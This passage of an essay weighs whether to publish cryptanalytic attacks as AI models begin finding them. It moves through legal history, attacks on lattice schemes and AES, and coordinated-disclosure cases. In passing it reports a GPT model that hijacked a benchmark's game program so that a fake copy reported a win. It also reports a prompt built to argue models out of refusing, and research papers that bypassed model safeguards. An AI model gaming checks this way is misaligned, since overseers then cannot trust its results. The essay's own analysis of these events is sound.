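The secrecy orders of 1978 had more force. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the other in October. Inman called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. The law that authorized the orders, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, stayed in place. It applies only to people who seek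 a patent, so it can't stop a researcher who publishes without applying for one.

Inman appealed for restraint in a speech in January 1979. He said he knew of no limits on publishing privately developed cryptology inside the United States, and that this was a danger. He thought any new restriction should cover only a small core of critical information, with the burden of proof on the government and review by a court.

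One of Inman's reasons supports the case for publishing. He feared that academics would rediscover and publish attacks the NSA was already using, and that foreign governments would then improve their ciphers. The head of the country's most experienced codebreaking agency thus expected published attacks to lead to repairs. Wallerstein reports that the government also worried that published design theory would shorten the working life of older American machines, some of them dating from soon after the Second World War. The security of those machines evidently depended in part on what outsiders didn't know.

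In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The others had no security clearance, so they accepted as a working assumption that some papers could harm national security. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency could suggest changes, deletions or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented, partly because he saw no workable line between basic research and its applications, and partly because he expected a voluntary system to become compulsory.

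By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases it reached agreement with those involved. Submission was voluntary, so these figures are weak evidence about the papers that nobody submitted. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concludes that the voluntary system "has failed". The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

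### *Bernstein v. United States*

The next test came from Bernstein, the author of the lattice blog, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules at the time covered encryption but left hash functions alone. Bernstein thought this absurd and wrote Snuffle, a short program that turns a hash function into an encryption method. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed an arms-export licence for the program, for his instructions in plain English, and even for the academic paper. (It dropped the demand about the paper after he sued in 1995.)

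Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. She later struck down the export licensing rules for encryption as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority objected that officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. The 90-day deadline did not apply to cases referred to the President, and applicants could not go to court. The majority called its holding narrow and did not say that all software is speech. The dissenting judge regarded encryption code mainly as a tool, since most people who download it want to encrypt something, not read the code.

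The appeals court withdrew its ruling later in 1999 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules. One provision, which the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* dates to January 2000, freed "publicly available" encryption source code from licensing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he had no standing to sue. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* describes Patel's 1997 decision as still the leading case on encryption and free speech. But other courts don't have to follow a trial-court decision, and the rule change probably did more for researchers than the precedent.

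Snuffle was also a way to protect messages, and no court in this history had to rule on code that breaks encryption. The dissent's point about function would carry more weight for such code.

The government still has several powers over publication. It can put a secrecy order on a patent application and classify the work of its own employees and contractors. It can also attach conditions to grants, as the National Science Foundation did in 1980 when it required Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days of review. In an extreme case, it can ask a court to block a publication, but the Ninth Circuit noted that it would have to prove that "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" would surely follow. A practical attack on encryption that banks and hospitals use might meet that test, but almost nothing in the published literature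 would. In all other cases, officials can only make requests, as the NSA reportedly did in 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

### Goldwasser's distinction

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a scheme should rest on its ability to withstand scrutiny and to change when somebody finds a flaw, and that the absence of known attacks is not enough. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published the essay on 4 December 2026, days after Anthropic published its lattice results and the AI companies privately disclosed other weaknesses to the government.

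Goldwasser then separates two policies that the December debate had treated as one. She calls caution about disclosing a discovery essential when the discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and prepare a defence. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself. Mathematics is not confined to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing.

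She therefore supports full publication only in part. She defends unrestricted research and open peer review, but she would let defenders know about a dangerous attack on a deployed scheme before it is published. Research and disclosure are also hard to separate, because researchers build on each other's published methods. A long enough delay in disclosure slows discovery for everyone outside the laboratory that developed the attack.

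The essay states that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products. Homomorphic encryption is generally based on lattice problems, so her company benefits if readers believe that lattices are safe and that the world needs more cryptography. The CIRG panel's estimate supports her most reassuring claim, that the new quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems, so readers don't have to take her word for it. They can judge her argument for continuing research themselves, and a vendor might just as easily have preferred fewer published attacks.

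### Attacks at machine speed

The main objection to full publication today is that its customs developed when serious breaks were rare and people found them at a human pace. By Wallerstein's figures, the field in 1982 had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so one agency could read everything. Designers had time to absorb each result. Those customs may fail when a model can produce several new attacks in a few months.

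This is partly right. The attacks that weakened the 2010 LWE proposal took a few bits at a time, and designers kept up by choosing larger dimensions, but a single paper lowered the estimate for HAWK-512 by at least 42 bits. Still, people worried about speed long before AI. Davida told a congressional hearing in 1980 that microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight, and the NSA's worry about a blockbuster paper dates from the same period. Large attacks were rare in lattice cryptography, but smaller ones never were.

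Defenders of openness reply that faster attacks increase the need for public review. If a model can find a flaw in days, a scheme that only humans have reviewed is less well tested than its age suggests. Attackers may have similar models, and they won't publish what they find. Goldwasser adds that designers can use the same tools to strengthen schemes, and should choose parameters with AI-driven improvements in mind. Keeping results private would also mean that only the few laboratories with the strongest models could check them, so those laboratories' mistakes would be more likely to go unnoticed.

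The case for publishing attacks in full seems decisive to me for schemes that nobody yet relies on, because a fast public break saves users from adopting something weak and there are no messages to expose. It also holds for most attacks on deployed schemes, because most, like the one on seven-round AES, are far from practical.

The case for publishing in full fails for a practical attack on a widely used scheme. More reviewers can confirm the attack and identify the affected systems sooner, but they can't make millions of organisations replace their software faster or protect messages that an eavesdropper has already stored. The lattice corrections went well largely because they came early enough for designers to change the parameters before most people depended on them.

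## The case for keeping to parameters that nobody relies on

Researchers could try to avoid ever holding a practical attack on a widely used scheme. They would attack only weakened versions, or schemes that nobody has adopted yet, and publish everything they find. Most machine-learning work on encryption already follows this pattern, though mostly for a different reason.

### Ways to make a target harmless

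Researchers often attack a cipher with fewer rounds than the full version, which shows how much margin the full cipher has. Some extra rounds can add far more security than others. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for language models, lists the best published attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES as taking about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. At a trillion operations a second, breaking six rounds would take about a second and breaking seven would take about 40 billion years.

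Researchers can also shrink the key or the dimension without changing the algebra, then run the whole attack and compare the computation it takes with the estimate. But shrinking a scheme properly is difficult. For most of their unbroken schemes, Fluri and colleagues had a language model propose three smaller versions, meant to take 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break. Some of the resized copies had flaws that the originals lack. One shrunken hash function ignored the last part of the message. Each model in the study had eight or nine wins that relied on such flaws, and these wins are useless as evidence about the real schemes.

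A sparse secret makes LWE easier while the dimension and modulus stay at real sizes. Saxena and colleagues published five datasets for training attack models. One has 512 unknowns and a 12-bit modulus, the same sizes as ML-KEM-512, but with an easier secret. Researchers can use such data to test whether a network extracts anything from realistic samples, and how few nonzero entries a designer can safely allow. The weakened problem can still be too large to solve by guessing. In dimension 256 with 31 ones, there are about 2^133 possible secrets. Li's PICANTE recovered one in 70 hours, while the shortest-vector attack took 230 to 240 hours on the same machines.

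Another option is to give the attacker more data than a real one could get, such as SALSA's millions of samples or the 2^105 chosen messages in the attack on seven-round AES. In May 2026 Alex Biryukov's team published such an attack on AIMer, a signature scheme that was among the winners of South Korea's post-quantum competition. AIMer's public key includes a value called an initialization vector, and the attack works if somebody has used one secret with many different vectors. With 127 vectors it takes under a minute, with 15 about an hour, and with 11 about 33 hours. (Fluri and colleagues gave language models the same problem, and none succeeded with 15 or fewer.) Attacks like this show whether the data contains enough information to find the key. Later researchers can then try to use less data, as Li did after SALSA.

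Challenge instances such as HAWK-256 let other people demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

Researchers can attack the full-strength version of a scheme that is still under review, rather than a weakened one, and what they learn applies directly to the real scheme. The harm is small only because nobody has adopted the scheme.

### Caution, or nothing stronger to publish

The papers give little sign that researchers chose weak targets to protect anyone. Wenger and colleagues began SALSA by training transformers on secrets whose entries could be any number up to the modulus. The models learned the arithmetic for a few small moduli when there were two unknowns, but every model failed when there were more. The team then moved to binary secrets, which were easier to learn, and presented the result as one that "may scale to attack real-world LWE-based cryptosystems".

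Li sorted LWE problems into three groups: those that exhaustive search can solve, medium-to-hard ones, and standardized ones. PICANTE targeted the middle group, but Li thought it had the potential to scale to the standardized schemes that it "cannot (yet)" break.

Stevens and colleagues wanted to reach dimension 1,024 because they hoped "to attack sparse secrets in real-world settings". The lattice-reduction program from earlier papers couldn't finish a single pass at that size in three days, so they added a faster one. In their impact statement, they write that the attack "does not threaten current standardized systems", but that a version able to handle more nonzero entries and smaller moduli would force a change of encryption standards. Yet they also recommend future work on modular arithmetic because progress there would probably lead to both improvements, and they promised to release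 their code. The impact statement is accurate about what the attack could do in 2024, but it includes no commitment not to develop the attack further.

Saxena and colleagues included no ethics statement with the TAPAS datasets. They chose the parameters for "a wide range of problem hardness", including settings from real and proposed standards. They ran their own tests on secrets with three or four nonzero cruel entries, because existing attacks could recover those. They justify the work by arguing that people should find and fix better attacks "before LWE is widely deployed". That timing was already optimistic in 2025 and is more so now that Chrome and Safari use ML-KEM.

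Fluri and colleagues picked parameter sizes at which a good attack should just about be feasible. As models improve, they plan to move to larger sizes, "progressively approaching the parameters of the original primitives". They justify the work in the prompt given to the tested models: "No production system anywhere relies on the exact configurations you will see here." That can't be true of every task, because the same prompt lists modern ciphers at full strength among the targets, and the benchmark's ciphers include AES and ChaCha, which protect a large share of internet traffic. The prompt also compares a model that declines to a chemistry student who refuses to titrate an acid in the lab. Safeguards in two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, still blocked the evaluation.

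Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CREBench*, chose targets and dealt with refusals differently. They used 48 standard ciphers at full strength but put them in programs that handle the key insecurely. A program might store the key in plain form, split it into pieces or generate it from a predictable seed. A model gets the compiled program and has to work out which input it accepts. With three attempts at each of 432 challenges, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 59%. The programs are artificial, but real programmers make the same mistakes with keys, so a model that does well here should also do well on carelessly written commercial software.

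Their ethics statement is franker than the others. In it they acknowledge "clear dual-use implications", name software cracking as a possible misuse, and say their purpose is to measure the risk. GPT-5.4 refused only 9 of 1,041 attempts, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that current safeguards are too weak, while Fluri and colleagues treated refusal as an obstacle to legitimate science. Both teams tested language models on cryptography in a sealed environment, so researchers evidently disagree about when an artificial target makes the work safe.

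None of these papers describes a stronger attack that the team could have carried out but chose not to. That doesn't make the results more dangerous. But if researchers keep to weak parameters only because their attacks fail on stronger ones, they will presumably target stronger ones once their attacks succeed there.

### Anthropic's results of July 2026

The most prominent example of publishing within these limits is a set of four results that Anthropic announced on 28 July 2026. In each case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best published attack.

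| Target | Part attacked | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, at challenge size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | About 2^99 operations | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work | Under 2^30 messages; runs on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery, no figures given |

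The HAWK paper counts the operations differently, as the first section explained. LEA is an internationally standardized cipher for low-power devices. Anthropic's announcement gives the running time of the LEA attack as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another, and the company was still working out the details. Anthropic also reported gains of less than tenfold against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

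For HAWK, one researcher supervised several copies of the model working together. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. They mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but had left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Two copies of the model investigated this. One abandoned the idea too early, but the other got it to work, and after they exchanged messages both reported a successful attack. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

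The AES attack cost about the same. At first the model refused to try, replying that AES was the most studied block cipher and there was nothing easy to find. A researcher wrote back that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas. It made some progress on six-round AES. The researcher then asked for seven rounds and, over the next few days, sent only three more substantive messages, all essentially telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing.

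The main idea came within a week. At one stage of the older attack, the attacker had to try 256 values and look each one up in an enormous table. The model's method computes a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, which offsets some of the gain, but other savings brought the total speedup to between 200 and 800 times, depending on how one measures running time.

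Anthropic published because "no production software will have to change as a result", but it still took other precautions. It sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, consulted academics, and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners. The attack went to NIST's public mailing list on the day of the announcement. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

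### Open results that people can test

The attack on HAWK shows this approach at its best. Anthropic released the paper and working code, so anyone could check the attack, look for the same weakness in related schemes or try to repair the design. Only HAWK's designers lost anything, and they had entered it in a competition that invites attacks.

Researchers can also test a claimed attack on a small target by running it. Anthropic could pick a random key for HAWK-256 or 13-round LEA and see whether the attack recovered it. Attacking seven-round AES is just as harmless, but that attack is far too large to run. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. By Anthropic's account, checking results took up most of its cryptography researchers' time. A model that produces many plausible attacks will produce some that don't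 work, and researchers can easily identify those when the target is small enough to break in practice.

Fluri and colleagues built their benchmark around this advantage. A model must submit a program, which the benchmark runs against fresh keys held in a separate container. In games where a blind guess would be right half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries. Running an attack is good evidence only if the attacker can't tamper with the test. In an early version of the benchmark, one of OpenAI's GPT models took control of the program running the games and had a fake copy report a win, which the checker accepted.

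Targets of increasing difficulty can also give designers early warning. The table below shows how many of the previously unbroken schemes Claude Mythos 5 broke at each size.

| Time allowed | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 49% | 31% | 23% | 16% |

Many of these wins came from errors in the shrunken copies or in the original code, so the percentages overstate the model's skill at mathematics. But anyone can repeat the measurement with the next model and see how far it has moved to the right, without waiting for it to break something people use.

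The rule is also simple to follow. A doctoral student with a new attack on eight rounds of a 22-round cipher doesn't have to decide which vendors to trust or how many months to wait. The other positions all require that kind of judgement. Avoiding it is an advantage in a field where small academic teams do much of the work.

### Discoveries that reach the full scheme

A researcher can choose to attack weak parameters, but this keeps the attack from working on stronger ones only if it depends on the weakness. The researcher doesn't find out whether it does until the attack exists.

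SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers, is the clearest example. It scrambles its internal state with an 18-step function. Earlier analysts had studied versions with fewer steps, or a smaller variant using large amounts of data. Two of the models that Fluri and colleagues tested, Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, independently found a flaw outside that function. If the message and its accompanying data are both empty, SpoC-128 skips one round of scrambling at the start. By encrypting one empty message and one short message with chosen settings, an attacker learns the whole internal state as it stands after a single use of the scrambling function. The function is reversible, so the attacker can run it backwards to recover the 128-bit key.

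The number of steps makes no difference to this attack. Anyone who had found it while working on a six-step SpoC, intending to do only harmless work, would already have had a complete break of the real cipher.

Mythos 5 found a second such flaw in KINDI, a scheme for exchanging keys. Such schemes usually protect against an attacker who submits altered ciphertexts by encrypting the decrypted message again and checking that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time, and supplied a proof that it was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. The proof is wrong because slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key. An attacker can work out the secret by observing which alterations leave the key unchanged.

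Fluri and colleagues deliberately included full-strength versions. Of the 14 schemes that the models broke at full strength, only SpoC and KINDI fell to a real flaw in the design. Ten others had errors in their code, and two had gaps in their specifications. Since the benchmark leaves out nearly all the competition winners, probably nobody was relying on either SpoC or KINDI. If the same two-query attack had worked on a winner, the researchers would have found a serious break, and the rule includes no plan for dealing with one.

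Agents make it harder to keep to parameters that nobody relies on. During the AES work, Anthropic's model proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher had to tell it to stay with the original target. In that case the switch was to something easier, but a system that reads the literature, proposes its own targets and works for days between messages may settle on a deployed scheme before anyone notices.

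In its July announcement, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found flaws in deployed cryptography and had to decide what to do about them. A rule about which parameters to study doesn't help a researcher who already knows the attack.

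### Settings that come into use, or never leave it

A setting that nobody relies on can also come into use later, and some applications already use sparse secrets. ML-KEM doesn't, so for its users SALSA attacks a setting they don't rely on. But HEAAN, a library for homomorphic encryption, uses secrets with only 64 nonzero entries out of 32,768. Li and colleagues noted in their VERDE paper that the homomorphic encryption community had considered making small sparse secrets a standard. An attack that worked at HEAAN's sizes would warn designers off a bad choice if it came before they adopted such a standard, but after that it would give attackers a method.

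Reduced-round versions of a cipher can come into use in the same way. ChaCha normally has 20 rounds, and Fluri and colleagues list at most seven and a half as broken, by an attack that needs more computation than anyone could carry out. Google's Adiantum, which encrypts storage on cheap Android phones, runs ChaCha for only 12 rounds because those phones have slow processors. By the usual convention, an attack on 12-round ChaCha would count as academic work on a weakened cipher, but it would affect people's phones.

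Old products are harder to track. Chen and colleagues chose their 48 ciphers because real applications use them, and the list includes DES, a standard from the 1970s, and Crypto-1, the cipher in older contactless cards. Crypto-1 uses a 48-bit key, so an attacker making a trillion guesses a second could try every possible key in under five minutes. Somebody testing a new technique might reasonably regard a key that short as a toy, even though a building with old door cards still depends on it. Anthropic described its SHA-1 improvement only as limited, but old software still uses that function too, despite the 2017 attack.

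A researcher who wants to follow this rule therefore has to check products as well as standards, including niche and obsolete ones. Someone could also start relying on the parameters after publication, when it is too late to take the paper back.

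## The case for telling designers and vendors first

A researcher whose attack affects a system in use can tell the people who can repair it before telling everyone else. This is called coordinated disclosure, and it is the usual practice for flaws in ordinary software. Researchers disagree about how long to wait before publishing. In Communications of the ACM, the journalist Bennie Mols gives the customary delay as six weeks for software and six months for hardware. Google's policy allows 90 days.

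Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in a dispute from the 1990s, which Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) recounts. One side argued that companies wouldn't fix their bugs unless the bugs were made public. The companies answered that publication let criminals exploit flaws before users had a patch. Coordinated disclosure gives the company time to write the patch, and the publication date discourages it from delaying.

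### When there is no vendor

When a flaw is mathematical, there is often no vendor who can send users a correction. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it can't change the software of the banks, hospitals and phone makers that follow it. If a researcher wrote to all of them in confidence, so many people would know about the flaw that it would amount to publishing it.

Telling designers first is easiest when nobody has adopted the scheme, as with HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers the month before the announcement. The five older cases below are harder. They concern two hash functions, a large family of faulty RSA keys, and the chips in travel cards and car keys.

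| Case | Who heard first | When the public heard | What stayed secret longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged MD5 certificate | Microsoft, Mozilla and, by the researchers' account, Verisign | December 2008 | Method for 10 weeks, code for five and a half months |
| SHA-1 collision | No advance notice announced | February 2017 | Code for a planned 90 days |
| ROCA keys | Infineon, eight and a half months ahead | October 2017 | Method for two weeks |
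| MIFARE Classic travel card | The Dutch government and NXP | March 2008 | Details for seven months |
| Megamos Crypto car key | EM Microelectronic, nine months before the planned talk | Summer 2013 | Paper for two more years |

### The forged MD5 certificate

A browser trusts a website if a certificate authority, a company on the browser's built-in list, has signed the site's certificate. In 2008 some authorities still signed a fingerprint computed with MD5, an old hash function, so two certificates with the same fingerprint could carry the same signature. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) forged a certificate that made its holder a certificate authority. They first prepared it so that its fingerprint would match that of an ordinary website certificate. They then bought the ordinary certificate from an authority called RapidSSL and copied its signature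 onto the forged one, which let them impersonate any secure website.

To make the fingerprints match, the team had to predict the serial number RapidSSL would use and the second at which it would sign. They succeeded on the fourth weekend, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and $657 worth of certificates.

Researchers had already published MD5 collisions in 2004 and, in 2007, the more flexible kind that this forgery needed. According to *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security* (2008), the team briefed browser makers under a non-disclosure agreement because it feared that a company would go to court to stop its talk. Microsoft then warned Verisign, RapidSSL's owner. Verisign complained that nobody had briefed it. Alexander Sotirov disputed this and published the team's emails with Verisign. In a reply that Liquidmatrix quotes, he said that the team had contacted Verisign before the talk,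 urged it to drop MD5 and reviewed its plans for doing so.

Within a day of the talk, Verisign had stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates and offered customers free replacements. The researchers had backdated their forged certificate so that it had already expired. They published the improved method in March 2009 and the code in June, after the major certificate authorities had moved away from MD5. They estimated that an experienced team would have needed at least a month to repeat the work without those details.

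The delay worked because only a few authorities had to change how they signed new certificates, and every browser already accepted the replacement, SHA-1. But those authorities had not switched after four years of published warnings, so the public demonstration probably did more than the private notice to make them switch.

### The SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 lasted until February 2017, when *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The announcement describes no private notice to other companies. The team, which included Marc Stevens from the MD5 forgery, published its research and a free detector at once, and Google added protection to Gmail and its office software. The team held back only the attack code, for 90 days, under Google's usual policy for bugs.

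It made sense to hold back the code in particular. Someone with only the paper would have had to repeat the computation, whose first phase alone took 6,500 processor-years. But the team had built its collision into the opening of a PDF file, so the rest of the file could vary. With the code, anyone could turn two suitable images into a pair of colliding PDFs without repeating the computation.

Dark Reading's *Google's SHA-1 countdown clock could undermine enterprise security* objected that 90 days was too short to replace SHA-1 in every product that used it. That was surely true, but no delay a researcher could reasonably accept would have been long enough, and Google had announced in 2014 that Chrome would move away from SHA-1. The detector was more useful than a longer wait, because a company could run it before replacing anything.

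### ROCA

The vendor in the ROCA case was Infineon, a German chip maker whose library generated RSA keys inside smartcards and security chips. At the end of January 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues found that the library's primes followed a pattern (*ROCA*, 2017). Anyone with a public key from the library could work out the private key, for at most $80 if the key had 1,024 bits and about $40,000 if it had 2,048.

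The team told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months. When it went public on 16 October, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had already released updates. The team also released a tool for people to test their own keys, but withheld the factoring method for another two weeks.

Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, describe how they worked the method out without waiting. They read the source code of the testing tool, which checks the remainders that a key leaves on division by small primes. An ordinary RSA key can leave any of 36 remainders when divided by 37. Infineon's keys left only 1, 10 or 26, and these are the powers of 10:

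- 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves 26.
- 26 × 10 = 260, which leaves 1, after which the sequence repeats.

Infineon's keys also left a remainder of only 1 or 10 when divided by 11. An RSA key is the product of two primes, so the simplest explanation was that each prime also left the same remainders as a power of some fixed number. The two researchers then tested real keys they had downloaded and identified the number as 65537.

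The unpublished paper's title mentioned Coppersmith, whose name cryptographers attach to a known algorithm that can factor an RSA key from one prime's remainder on division by a large enough number. For a 2,048-bit key, that number must be about 512 bits long. Infineon's pattern left few enough possible remainders to try one by one. Bernstein and Lange had the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part-time, they had code that ran 5 to 25% faster than the original.

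So withholding the method achieved very little once the tool was out. The team could hardly have withheld the tool as well, because people needed it to tell whether their keys were weak. With an ordinary bug, a vendor can often tell users which version to replace, but here the test for a weak key also described the weakness.

The eight months also helped Estonia little, though it had about 750,000 identity cards with the flawed chips. Postimees' *Cyber lollygagging cost the state millions* reports that Infineon told the cards' manufacturer, Gemalto, about the flaw on 14 June, more than four months after hearing from the researchers. Gemalto's local representative wrote that he told two Estonian agencies on 15 June. In ERR News' *Ratas*, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said that the contract required a digitally signed notice and that the state never received one. In *Estonia resolves its ID-card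 crisis*, the state's information-security authority, RIA, dates the warning to 30 August and says it came from the researchers.

By that account, Estonia had less than seven weeks before the public announcement, and it held local elections with online voting in that time. It blocked the affected keys on 3 November. Postimees puts the direct cost at €4 million or more, plus at least as much in staff time, and blames it on the silence.

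### Two courts, two answers

A vendor that hears first can also use the time to go to court. The MIFARE Classic chip, which relies on the 48-bit cipher Crypto-1, was used around the world to open doors and served as a ticket on Dutch public transport and in London's Oyster card. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen showed that the chip was insecure and informed the Dutch government and NXP, the manufacturer, in confidence (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008). They sent NXP their draft paper in June, and in July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block its publication.

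NXP argued that the paper would appear before the company could add protection. DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) quotes an NXP director as wanting to prevent large-scale cloning. The judge let the researchers publish, reasoning that a democratic society needs to learn of a product's faults to act on them, and found that they had acted with due care. Silicon Semiconductor reports that the court attributed NXP's losses to making and selling a faulty chip rather than to the publication.

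The English High Court went the other way in 2013. Megamos Crypto is a chip in a car key that must prove itself to the car before the engine will start. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, recovered its secret key in three ways:

- One attack exploits the cipher itself. It needs two overheard exchanges between key and car, and computation equal to about 2^49 encryptions.
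- Another overwrites the secret key piece by piece, which is possible because many chips were unlocked or had a publicly known PIN. In tests it took 30 minutes, and the researchers then started the cars.
- The last takes a few minutes on a laptop and works where the car maker had chosen a weak key, such as one beginning with 32 zeros.

The researchers told the chip's maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the paper. Mols reports that EM reacted slowly and that Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. A month later the judge granted Volkswagen an injunction, ranking "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" above academic free speech. The researchers withdrew the paper, and Roel Verdult gave a talk that August without describing the flaw. Mols quotes Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, who thought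 the judge had misunderstood both secure design and responsible disclosure.

The paper appeared in 2015, with one sentence removed. According to Bitdefender, the software from which the researchers had extracted the cipher had been online since 2009, so a capable thief could also have extracted it at any time during the ban. In their closing statement, which SOLV quotes, the researchers mention measures against the two attacks that depend on badly configured keys, but none against the attack on the cipher, which no change of settings could stop. Nine months' notice seems to have been enough to fix what could be fixed, and I see no sign that two more years of silence helped the cars already on the road.

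Both rulings were preliminary, and neither gives researchers elsewhere much certainty. The Dutch judge treated careful notice as a reason to allow publication, but the researchers in the English case lost even though they had waited longer than the customary six months.

### What conferences require

Conferences have started to turn these customs into written rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 requirements of six security conferences. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) both require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX authors must also identify who could gain or suffer from the work, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must say how they reduced the harms, or list the ones that remain. At S&P, harm analysis and mitigation are conditional or only encouraged. Coordinated disclosure applies at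 both conferences only if the authors have found a vulnerability. All six conferences can reject a paper whose authors ignore the ethics rules.

None of the seven requirements in the comparison is specific to mathematics. Happe and Cito's own checklist tells authors to notify "the respective vendors", which gives little guidance to someone who has weakened a hash function. The comparison also covers only security conferences. It leaves out those of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, such as Crypto, where the MD5 team published its method, so it doesn't show what that association asks of authors.

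Happe and Cito also checked what authors do in a neighbouring field by reading 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language-model agents that break into computer systems.

| What the authors reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protecting their own experiment from accidents | 49 |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 31 |
| Releasing the code publicly | 21 |
| Bypassing a language model's safeguards | 9 |
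| Taking at least one concrete step against misuse | 8 |
| Withholding or restricting code for security reasons | 4 |
| Finding a new vulnerability and telling the vendor | 1 |

Only one team found a new vulnerability, so the survey can't show how often researchers in this field tell vendors. Better evidence comes from the nine papers that bypassed a model's safeguards. None of them reported the bypass to the company behind the model, although a bypass is also a weakness that could be fixed. Researchers apparently notify a vendor when they recognise a familiar kind of bug, and they may not recognise an advance in cryptanalysis as one either.

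These counts cover what authors wrote, and some may have taken steps they didn't mention. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harm without reducing it.

### What a head start is worth

Coordinated disclosure gives defenders time to prepare before attackers learn the method, and it still ends in publication. If the ROCA team had published everything in February 2017, criminals would have had the method on the same day as Microsoft. Instead, five large vendors had updates ready by October, and other researchers could examine the full paper before the end of that month. Private notice also lets the people who know a design best check the claim. If the attack doesn't work, they can say so before anyone replaces a sound scheme.

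This argument is strongest when a few organisations can protect nearly everyone, as the certificate authorities could in 2008. It weakens as the number of separate repairs needed grows. Delaying publication also does not protect encrypted messages that somebody has already stored.

### Vendors that stall

The most common complaint is that vendors do nothing with the time they are given. EM's slow reaction is one example, and Infineon's four-month wait before telling Gemalto is arguably another. In a 2025 talk summarised on Bruce Schneier's blog, Kendra Albert argued that the legal agreements around disclosure now silence researchers while letting companies leave flaws unfixed. The disclosure movement of the early 2000s set out to prevent this.

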